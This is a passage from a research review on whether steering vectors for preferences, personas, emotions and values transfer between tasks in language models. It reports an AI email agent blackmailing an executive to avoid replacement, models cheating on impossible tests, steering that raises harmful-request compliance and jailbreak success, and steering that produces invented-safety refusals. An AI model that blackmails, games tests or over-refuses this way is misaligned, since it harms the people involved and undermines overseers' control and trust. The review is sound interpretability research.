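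The experiments show the bad half of this contrast more clearly than the good half. Positive steering at a strength of 5%, with the vector added at every token, raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65% instead of making it kinder. Harmful requests are among the tasks the assistant normally likes least, so a vector that only strengthened its existing preferences should have produced more refusals. The vector may instead raise the appeal of whatever text it is added to, including the request itself, which would also explain why it can make Damien Kross choose a harmless task.

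### Is the vector just obedience?

A simpler explanation for the evil persona's behaviour is that the vector might make the model more likely to follow the prompt, which tells it to be evil. Without steering, Gemma sometimes refused to play Damien Kross. When asked about a meaningful life, it described itself as a harmless assistant and recommended connection and growth, whereas with steering it praised betrayal and screams.

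Gilg and colleagues give several replies, the best of which is that the vector can make the evil persona choose a harmless task, the opposite of what its prompt calls for. They also moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, away from the choice. Steering still moved the evil persona's choices between about 10% and 90%, compared with 6% and 94% when the prompt was next to the choice.

Their other replies concern the assistant, which has no persona prompt to obey. They trained the probe only on the assistant, although a signal for obedience could still correlate with the assistant's preferences. Steering also changes the assistant in ways that don't look like obedience. In open-ended tests, negative steering made it refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, and strong positive steering made it turn down some work as beneath it.

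These replies are convincing against obedience as an explanation of the choice experiments, but less so for free writing, where it is hard to separate accepting the role from becoming more evil. Gilg and colleagues say that the questions used for the evilness ratings gave the model nothing to refuse, but the model could still refuse the role, as it did in their example. They also accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on following instructions or on making a task more prominent. A useful test would be to steer only the runs in which the model already plays the evil character without protest.

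### Where the sharing runs out

All the steering results come from Gemma. In a small pilot on Qwen, with ten pairs of tasks, steering at the best layer moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Raising the steering strength to as much as twice the activations' typical length didn't help much. Yet the probe read Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may weaken an edit made along a single direction. Researchers therefore can't necessarily change a preference by steering along the direction they use to read it.

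Transfer also depends on how a persona gets into the model. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave like a sadist, changing its weights as well as its prompt. The assistant's probe then predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's at 0.05, which is essentially no transfer. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe carried some information about the preferences of eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. The lack of transfer with the sadist could therefore be due to the larger model, the type of training or the extremity of the character.

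Adding the preference vector is enough to change a choice in Gemma, but the model can also choose without it. When Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from every token, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, and removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the vector did.

The abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas". The October 2026 version makes the more cautious claim that "some preference information transfers", which fits the evidence better. The paper's claim about steering, however, is stronger than the one in an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which reported only a weak effect.

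### The speaker's emotion and the listener's

Emotions raise the same question about ownership. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Finding a "fear" vector therefore doesn't show whose fear it represents, or what the model will do when researchers add the vector.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt it, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

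To separate one person's emotion from another's, they also generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They could then measure either side's emotion during either side's turn, which gives four vectors for every emotion:

| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| On the human's turns | present speaker | other speaker |
| On the assistant's turns | other speaker | present speaker |

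The two present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. The model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the listener, rather than the assistant from the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern after renaming the two sides "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the distinction seems to apply to any two characters in a conversation. The model may also have representations specific to the assistant that the researchers did not find.

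Smolensky's formula predicts roughly what Sofroniew and colleagues found. If the two roles are at right angles, fear in one role should be at right angles to fear in the other, while fear should resemble anxiety equally closely within each role. However, some vectors for different emotions overlap across the roles. For example, the vector for an angry listener partly resembles the vectors for a speaker who is sorry (a cosine of 0.36) or guilty (0.34). It may contain a typical reaction to anger as well as the anger itself.

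### One emotion in two roles

In the most direct test of these roles, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the reply to "Hi, Claude." with the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion.

| Emotion | Present-speaker vector | Other-speaker vector |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | The assistant says it doesn't know what to do and asks for help | The assistant tells the user they are safe |
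| Nervous | The assistant is unsure whether to say anything | The assistant tells the user not to worry |
| Angry | The assistant sounds confrontational | The assistant apologises to an upset user |

The emotion is the same in both columns, but the assistant expresses it in one and responds to it in the other. Overlaps between vectors might explain some of this. For example, if the vector for an angry listener contains guilt, it could produce an apology without representing the user as angry. But overlap doesn't explain the result for nervousness, because the vector for a nervous listener most resembles those for an impatient, grumpy or irritated speaker, yet steering with it made the assistant reassuring.

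The evidence is still limited. Sofroniew and colleagues published one reply per vector and did not report how often each kind of reply occurred. Some replies made little sense. For example, with the vector for a surprised listener, the assistant welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

Both vectors also came from the assistant's turns and were applied to an assistant's turn. The test shows that the role matters, but not that a vector built from one character's turns can steer another character. The similarity between the human's and the assistant's vectors suggests that it should. A direct test would build a vector from Person 1's turns and use it to steer the assistant.

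### Desperation, calm and blackmail

The vectors from the stories come closer to that test, because Sofroniew and colleagues derived them from fictional characters and used them to steer the assistant. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often Alex used the affair to blackmail the executive. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

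| Steering at 5% of typical activation length | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither a general disturbance from steering nor a negative mood is enough to explain the effect of desperation.

Steering toward anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail became more common up to a strength of about 2.5% and then less common. At 10%, Alex angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. As with the single words that rise and then fall under stronger steering, one harmful act gave way to another that the researchers weren't counting, so the lower blackmail rate did not mean that the model was behaving better. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the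 same result.

The vectors for desperation and calm also transferred to a very different situation. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often it cheated. The rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it. For calm, the rate fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range. In one example, steering towards desperation made the model cheat with no sign of desperation in what it wrote.

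Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect preferences. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and added an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities. They then scored the activities with Elo ratings, as in chess. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77% of choices against a previously equal alternative. The "hostile" vector lowered it by 303 points, which reduces that share to about 15%. As with Gemma's preference vector, steering an option's description toward good or bad changed which option the model chose.

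But most of these steering experiments never varied whose emotion the vector represented:

| Result | Compares speaker with listener | Changes the model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities between vectors in human–assistant dialogues | yes | no |
| The same pattern for Person 1 and Person 2 | yes | no |
| Replies to "Hi, Claude." | yes | yes |
| Choices between activities | no | yes |
| Blackmail | no | yes |
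| Cheating on programming tasks | no | yes |

The blackmail results show that an emotion vector built from stories can change what the assistant does. They do not show whether this effect requires the model to attribute the desperation to Alex. Repeating the experiment with the other-speaker vector for "desperate" would test this. If the speaker's role matters, that vector should make Alex treat the executive as desperate, and perhaps offer him help, rather than make Alex more likely to threaten him.

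## Do interventions on values and traits carry over between tasks?

Values matter most when there is a choice to make. Someone who values security will tend to pick the safe job over the exciting one and the cautious investment over the risky one. The topics differ, but security has the same role in both choices, as the reason for picking one option over the other. It has no role when the same person converts metres into feet.

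A steering vector for security could therefore fail in a new task for two reasons. The model might not use the vector's direction when it makes the new choice, or the task might not offer a choice that depends on security. The preference vector did not have the second problem, because every test of it on Gemma's choices offered two tasks to choose between. Studies of other values and traits cover a wider range of settings, but few of them can distinguish between the two failures.

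### How steerable is a trait?

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. The sets covered traits such as wanting power, being interested in science and subscribing to utilitarianism. Each question had two answers, labelled A and B, one of which showed the trait. Tan and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the letter of each answer and used the average difference between the two as the steering vector.

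They added the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured, in log odds, how strongly the model favoured the answer that showed the trait. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these results. If each unit of strength adds 2 to the log odds, the steerability is 2.

Average steerability can hide failures. If a vector adds 3 to the log odds on half the questions and subtracts 1 on the other half, its average steerability is 1, even though it backfires half the time. With the real vectors, steerability varied widely between questions about the same trait, and for several traits the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions.

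Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues made the answer showing the trait A as often as B, but some traits were still easier to steer when that answer was A, and others when it was B. The questions for each trait all had the same form, so a change of role is unlikely to explain these failures.

They then added an instruction to the prompt. For a trait such as believing that no humans are watching, it was something like "You believe you are being watched by humans", or its opposite. Traits that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the new one (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama-2-7B and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14B). But steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen, and for several traits it transferred poorly. Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts, though this relationship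 was weak. This pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

Steerability also measures only the slope k in the earlier formula for log odds, b + kα. If an instruction against a trait lowers the starting point b, reaching the same log odds takes a stronger edit even when steerability transfers perfectly.

### Moving a writing style to a new task

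A multiple-choice question always lets the model express the trait. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested a larger change, to tasks that may not give the model a chance to express it. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, including rhetorical questions, archaic language and a formal tone. For each preference, they had a model answer general questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" with and without the style, and took the difference between the average activations as the vector. They tuned each vector's strength on similar questions, then used it to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models wrote summaries or emails based on a document.

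In both models, second-person writing and the use of headers transferred poorly, while tweet-style writing became much stronger. More traits lost much of their effect in summaries than in emails.

Some of this could depend on how well the trait suits the new task. A short summary has little use for headers but already looks a bit like a tweet. The second-person result is harder to explain this way, since Subbiah and colleagues tested it on emails, which normally address someone. Requesting each style in the prompt would help check this explanation. If even an explicit request produced few headers in a summary, the problem would be the task rather than the vector.

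The gaps could have other explanations too. One judge model scored the original questions from 0 to 100, and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so part of a gap may come from the judges. Tweet style was also among the ten weakest traits on the original questions in both models, which gave it plenty of room to improve. Each preference appeared in only one of the two writing tasks, so comparing summaries with emails also means comparing different traits.

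Vectors can lose their effect even when the task stays the same. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two style vectors at once to the original kind of question, average trait scores fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on how they combined the vectors.

### Getting a model to admit that it used a hint

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied faithfulness, a trait that has a clear place in every test. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. Models often choose the hinted option without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between runs that mentioned the hint and runs that didn't.

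They used four kinds of hint on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and also tried the professor hint on the exam-style MMLU and the reasoning tasks in BBH. Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3-12B, the largest of their three models. It increased how often the model mentioned the professor hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

The source of the vector made little difference. For every transfer, Nguyen and colleagues compared the vector's effect in the new setting with its effect in the setting where it was built, and with the effect of a vector built in the new setting.

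| Transfer between | Correlation with the source setting's own effect | Correlation with the receiving setting's own effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Datasets | 0.22 | 0.97 |

The correlations in the last column are somewhat inflated because both effects came from the same questions and the same unsteered answers. Using separate halves of the questions lowered them to about 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for datasets, though smaller samples also add noise. In Qwen-3.5-9B, even vectors from datasets where steering had no effect worked on GPQA.

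The role stayed the same throughout these tests, and only the hint's wording or the subject of the question changed. The vectors transferred, as a role-based account would predict, but that account doesn't explain why the effect was so much larger on MMLU. Room for improvement doesn't explain it either, because MMLU had less of it. Before steering, Gemma-3-12B mentioned the hint in 62% of its MMLU answers, compared with 47% on GPQA across the four hints. Tripling the strength from 2.5 to 7.5 left the average effect on GPQA at about 7 points, which suggests a limit on the effect rather than a need for stronger steering. Nguyen and colleagues also chose a separate layer for each vector, so differences between layers could explain some of the differences between settings.

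The tendency that transferred seems to be admitting the hint rather than following it. On MMLU, the share of answers that matched the hint rose only from 32% to 35%, while the share of those answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

### Does a "utilitarian" vector carry utilitarianism?

Vectors from different hints are interchangeable, which is encouraging because they all have the same purpose. Interchangeability would be a problem for vectors meant to steer in opposite directions. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested this with Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

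They built a vector for each framework from the difference between two instructions. One asked the model to decide a dilemma by applying the framework, and the other asked only for a decision with reasons. They added the vectors while three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered new dilemmas. A judge model scored every answer for both frameworks, whichever vector was added. It awarded up to two points each for using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it, and the total was divided by six.

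The following made-up averages show why both scores matter.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian instruction in the prompt | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Kantian vector | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The utilitarian vector raised both the utilitarian score and the Kantian score by 0.08, and the Kantian vector had exactly the same effects. Someone who looked only at the utilitarian score would therefore wrongly conclude that the utilitarian vector worked.

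The real results followed this pattern closely. Changing the framework named in the prompt changed a framework's score by 0.74 to 0.98 points on average. Switching between the two vectors changed it by reliably less than 1/12 of a point in every configuration of the main test. At the higher strength, 5–31% of matched pairs of vectors even produced identical answers, word for word. (In Qwen, most of these were also identical to the unsteered answer, so the vectors had simply done nothing.)

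The geometry of the vectors explains why. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a difference d:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

If the vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, d makes up (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. At a cosine of 0.88, that is 6%, and Xu and Sun measured 5–8%. The shared part points in much the same direction as a vector built from an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework.

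So a "utilitarian" vector built this way mostly prompts the model to apply some ethical theory, and only slightly steers it toward utilitarianism. In the terms used for entities, it conveys the role ("the theory that decides this case") much better than the filler (utilitarianism). J-lens swaps of countries instead replaced the filler and left the question to determine its role.

The main test used fairly weak edits, at most half the length of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. Stronger edits helped somewhat. At twice the natural length, the best pair of vectors produced about a sixth of the separation that prompting produced. Steering with d alone produced a quarter to four tenths of prompting's separation before the answers deteriorated too much, so the models have some direction that distinguishes the theories. The method also separated an optimistic tone from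 a pessimistic one.

Xu and Sun then copied the activations at the prompt's final token, at every layer, from a run with the framework instruction. This recovered at most a tenth of the instruction's effect. The model probably keeps attending to the instruction's tokens as it writes, and an edit at one token can't replace them.

The evidence comes from at most 32 new dilemmas. A second judge model's Kantian scores agreed only weakly with the first's, although both judges' scores supported the same conclusions about which edits could separate the frameworks. The scores also measure the reasons in an answer, not its verdict, so a vector could change what the model recommends without changing the mixture of reasons.

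*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found that steering affected verdicts. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B along a direction meant to separate questions beginning "Given the social rule that" from questions beginning "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". This changed the log odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable" by about 1.7 on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for two random directions. The effect also depended on how the question was framed, so steering didn't just push the model towards approval.

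The direction may largely reflect wording, though. On 32 questions with new phrasing, it identified the framing 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple list of keywords. Shi therefore claims only that the model is sensitive to the framing, not that it has adopted a moral theory. In both studies, the ethical consideration has the same role in the new cases as in the old ones. It remains unclear how much of the particular consideration the vector contains.

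### A value or an instruction to express it?

Xu and Sun's vectors came from instructions, which may be why they contain a general request. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared vectors built with and without instructions. For each of the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and tradition, they built an *intrinsic* vector by comparing ordinary answers that happened to express the value with answers that didn't. They built a *prompted* vector the same way, but from answers written under an instruction to prioritise the value.

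They tested both on a standard questionnaire, in which the model rates how similar it is to the people described, and on free-form versions of the same items. All the vectors came from English text. The table gives the average increase in the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Intrinsic vector | Prompted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire in English (1–6 scale) | +1.86 | +2.44 |
| Questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean | +1.71 | +2.15 |
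| Free-form answers in English (0–10 scale) | +1.03 | +1.12 |
| Free-form answers in the other four languages | +0.96 | +1.02 |

Translation made little difference, as we would expect if it changes only the form of the question. The format mattered more, since scores rose by 1.86 on the questionnaire, or 37% of its scale's range, but by 1.03 on free-form answers, or 10% of that scale's range. The smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that the value had less of a role in free-form answers, because Han and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked well on the questionnaire. The scoring also differed, as the model rated itself on the questionnaire, while a judge model scored the free-form answers.

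They also wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict, so that the model has to choose between them rather than describe itself. Answers steered with either kind of vector expressed the target value more strongly than unsteered answers did. This is promising evidence of transfer from self-description to choice. However, an answer might express a value more strongly by discussing it more, without recommending a different action.

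Prompted and intrinsic vectors overlap, but the prompted ones also contain something the intrinsic ones lack. After Han and colleagues removed everything a prompted vector shared with its intrinsic counterpart, it still raised questionnaire scores by an average of 1.62 points across the five languages, down from 2.21. Removing the shared part from the intrinsic vectors reduced their effect more, from 1.74 points to 0.47.

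The extra part was similar for all ten values, which suggested that it had little to do with any particular one. Han and colleagues averaged it across the values and added the result to Llama-3.1-8B while giving the model harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged compliance. On one benchmark, the success rate of these attacks rose from 13% to 97%. Apparently, much of what the instruction had added to the vectors was a tendency to do what the prompt asks.

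This could make a prompted vector seem to transfer better than it does. Obedience is relevant to almost any task that includes an instruction, even when the value is not. A vector for tradition might therefore keep working in new settings because it makes the model follow instructions, and we could mistake this for the transfer of a value.

### Do related values move together?

Another way to find out what a value vector contains is to see what it does to other values. In Schwartz's theory, values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. The theory then gives an expected similarity for each pair:

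expected similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between the values)

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

They compared seven steering methods. Four start from the difference between activations on answers that express a value and answers that don't. The other three optimise a vector directly to make the model favour the right answers. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction training, similarities between vectors from the first group correlated with the theory at 0.27 to 0.51. The correlation was only 0.03 to 0.12 for the optimised vectors, although they steered their target values about as well.

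Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards each value and measured the effect on questions about each of the other 19, giving 380 combinations. Here too, the first group of methods shifted related values more in line with the theory, while the optimised vectors showed almost no such pattern. A vector can therefore pass a test on its own value without capturing much of that value's meaning.

The apparent conflict between this result and Xu and Sun's may come from how Abootorabi and colleagues processed their data. Vectors that affect related and opposing values differently can't be fully interchangeable, but Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, which would remove any general request to express values. They also adjusted the behavioural results for how strongly each vector steered overall and how easily each value moved. Suppose steering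 towards benevolence makes the model choose answers expressing universalism 12 percentage points more often, and answers expressing power 8 points more often. If the average increase is 10 points, the adjusted results are +2 and −2. The −2 then counts as moving power in the right direction, even though answers expressing power became more common.

The two findings are compatible because a shared part can dominate the vectors while the small remainder keeps the order the theory predicts. Instruction training may also matter, because Xu and Sun used only instruction-tuned models. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation for the standard activation-difference method fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

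Part of the order might come from the texts used to build the vectors. One argument can express several values, so neighbouring values may share examples. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with only one value, the correlations fell but the gap between the two groups of methods remained. The model chose between two answers in every test, so the role stayed fixed and only the value at stake changed.

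### Recognising a value and acting on it

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, did change the role. They trained directions on abstract explanations of ten values, including equality and curiosity, and then steered six open models along those directions in three tasks. In the first, the model judged whether an abstract explanation concerned the value, and in the second, whether a concrete event did. In the third, it chose between two actions, one of which fitted the value better.

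Steering changed the judgements about events and the choices between actions, but not the judgements about abstract explanations. The model has to recognise a value when it judges events and use the value to decide when it chooses actions, so the edit seems to work in two roles. But the edit might only make equality more prominent, so that the model detects it in more events and picks the action associated with it, without giving it more weight as a reason. A test could distinguish these explanations by using two actions that are equally relevant to equality, one promoting it and the other violating it.

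Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering had little effect in the first task because abstract values act as stable anchors in the model. The models' starting probabilities may be a simpler explanation. The models were already almost certain about most abstract explanations, whereas the researchers had removed such cases from the other two tasks. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 0.25% only to about 0.7%. The edit could therefore have shifted the log odds equally in all three tasks and still appeared to fail in the first.

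### What about goals?

There is very little evidence on whether edits to a model's goals transfer. Tan and colleagues tested steering under several prompts, on traits that included wanting power, seeking wealth and wanting to avoid being shut down. But the model only had to choose between statements about what it would do or want, not pursue a goal.

In the closest result, Han and colleagues found that vectors built from answers to ordinary user questions also changed a model's behaviour in text-based adventure games. They tested the vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of such games that tracks harmful behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, and the vector for benevolence reduced both.

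But power in this sense is a broad value that a player could act on at almost any point in a game. A goal such as delivering a package or winning a negotiation is much more specific. Researchers could test whether an edit to such a goal transfers by building the edit in one task and applying it in another where the model can pursue the same goal by different means. They would need to try the edit at several strengths, since Pinto found that the midpoint of a refusal vector can shift when a model works as an agent.

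## Can transfer be predicted before the intervention is made?

Researchers would like to predict whether an edit will work in a new setting, because testing it at many strengths takes a lot of computing time and somebody has to judge the output. Several measurements now predict fairly well whether a steering vector will work, but nearly all the evidence comes from testing vectors on the kind of task that produced them. Predicting whether a vector will still work on a different task is harder, and few researchers have tried it.

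### Five measurements

Most steering vectors come from pairs of examples, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how consistent such pairs are. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the difference within each pair and the finished vector. It is 1 if every pair differs in exactly the same direction. The discriminability index, d′, compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them, measured along the vector:

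d′ = distance between the group averages / typical standard deviation within a group

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a similar ratio that counts the spread in every direction:

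signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the vector)² / total variance within the two groups

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured whether the model's answer is already readable partway through the network. The measure, called linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first at a given layer. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the model per prompt and no training.

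In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) worked with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from thousands of features, each with its own direction. They measured how crowded a feature's surroundings are by averaging the cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest ones, which doesn't require running the language model. They then looked for the lowest strength at which adding a feature's direction raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

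| Measurement | Tested on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement and d′ (Braun) | 36 traits, Llama-2-7B | significant for both |
| Signal-to-noise ratio (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | 38 datasets, six models | 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability |
| Linear accessibility (Billa) | 24 two-answer concepts, five models | 0.86 to 0.91 with the gain in probability |
| Crowding (Khan and colleagues) | 73 features, Gemma-2-9B | −0.55 with the strength needed |
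| Crowding (Khan and colleagues) | 300 features, Llama-3.1-8B | about −0.2 with the strength needed |

None of these correlations measures transfer to a new kind of task.

### What do they pick up?

Consistent training pairs seem to indicate a clean direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction for a trait. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the recovered vector matched that direction. Even if a direction is clean, the model may not use it on a different task.

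Braun also built the vector for each trait in seven ways, some with instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Two vectors for the same trait could be almost at right angles (a cosine of 0.07), yet the seven methods tended to succeed and fail on the same traits. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the trait and the test than on how the vector was built. Similarly, for the vectors for admitting the use of a hint, the setting where they were applied mattered more than the one they came from. Anyone predicting transfer should probably take these measurements in the new setting as well as the old one.

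Within a single setting, the measurements already reduce the number of trial runs needed. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) computed d′ at 22 layers for five traits in three models, then steered only at the three layers with the highest values. On multiple-choice questions, this achieved a median of 97% of a full search's improvement, with 15 trial runs instead of 110. In free text, the median was 90–100%, depending on how they built the vector.

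Linear accessibility has the highest correlations in the table, partly because of easy cases in which the lens can't decode an answer at any layer and steering towards that answer does almost nothing. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or more in three others. It was 0.18 across concepts that differed in question format and number of possible answers.

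Accessibility may also predict whether a vector carries an answer into other prompts, rather than whether it transfers through a role. Billa built each vector from prompts that share an answer and measured whether that answer became likelier in other prompts. In a demonstration, a vector for "Paris" made a small model complete "The capital of England is" with "Paris". The vector seems to have carried the answer itself, because replacing the country and letting the model look up its capital would have required a vector for France. Nadaf's vectors usually produced the right capital in a model where the lens could rarely read it, so a forecast based on accessibility might have wrongly predicted that they would fail.

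Features in crowded surroundings need less strength to steer, and Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because pushing one feature also pushes its neighbours. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard ones. An edit that needs little strength may therefore be changing several related things at once, so needing little strength doesn't show that it fits its role well. Crowding also predicted how features ranked by the strength they needed better than it predicted the strength itself, and in Qwen3-8B it didn't predict even the ranking among the features that worked.

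### Forecasts that failed

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether a larger separation between positive and negative examples predicts better steering. Across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, the correlation between the two was −0.045.

This appears to contradict Braun, as well as Bhattarai and Alhanai, but the measurements differ. Bas and Novak used the gap between the two groups without dividing it by the spread, and a wide gap means little if the examples are scattered even more widely. It is also unclear what the gap measures, because they describe it as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. Finally, they scored free text, whereas the other two studies used multiple-choice questions.

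The type of behaviour was a better guide to how well steering worked than the gap was. For personality traits, steering matched an ordinary prompt, averaging 90.8 out of 100 against the prompt's 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and the prompt scored 89.1. Impersonating a public figure such as Curie requires facts about the person, which a single direction may not supply.

Hundia and colleagues also measured where each steered answer lay along the line between the two groups. On multiple-choice questions with a high d′, this position predicted whether steering had worked on that example, but in free text the results were inconsistent across traits and models.

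Pinto made the clearest attempt to forecast a shift between settings. Before steering Gemma-3-12B as an agent, Pinto publicly recorded a prediction that it would need stronger steering than in chat, but it needed weaker steering. The predictor had perfectly ranked the earlier models, of which there were only five.

Pinto also tested, on four models, whether Billa's linear accessibility could predict the shift. Predictions based on accessibility had over 300 times the squared error of simply predicting the average shift, though Billa never claimed that accessibility would predict such a shift. Another of Billa's measurements, how much small random changes to an activation alter the output, predicted the shift far better on the same models. Four models are too few to make either result reliable.

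### Predicting a move between settings

The most accurate predictor of transfer concerns reading a model, not steering it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in one domain, such as logic or fiction, and tested them in others. To compare two probe directions a and b, they used a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot:

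weighted similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new domain. The probes a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 9 across the examples, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes mostly agree because they differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first.

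In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found the same advantage across eight combinations of model, layer and subject. But the formula needs a probe from the new domain. A researcher with the labelled examples to train one could test the old probe on them directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

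The same number may not predict steering. Ying and colleagues found directions that detect truth in every domain, but steering along them made the model slightly worse at favouring correct answers. Steering along directions specific to one domain made it better at this.

The ordinary cosine between steering vectors doesn't reliably predict transfer either. Nguyen and colleagues found that in Gemma-3-12B, a vector from one set of reasoning tasks transferred to other datasets even though its direction was not similar to those of the datasets' own vectors. In Qwen-3.5-9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, but steering mostly had no effect. Nadaf's templates led to a similar conclusion.

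Two earlier results come closer to a useful forecast, though neither predicts how strong an edit must be. Workspace loading predicted which J-lens swaps would work under several questions, and transfer was slightly better between more closely related relations.

### Five questions to ask beforehand

Predictions from research on analogy, together with the effects of output format seen in steering experiments, suggest a simple way to forecast transfer, but it still needs testing.

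To check whether the new task has the role, the researcher should describe the role before seeing any steering results, for example as "the attitude that decides between a safe option and a risky one". They can then quickly test the task with a plain instruction. If asking for caution in words doesn't change the output, a caution vector probably won't change it either.

*Does the model represent and use the role in the same way?* A classifier can show whether caution is readable in the new task, but that information may not affect the model's answer. The product w·v is more relevant because it uses the gradient to estimate k, the push towards a cautious answer. Given the starting log odds b, the predicted midpoint is −b/k.

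| Setting | b | k | Predicted midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | −2 | 2 | 1 |
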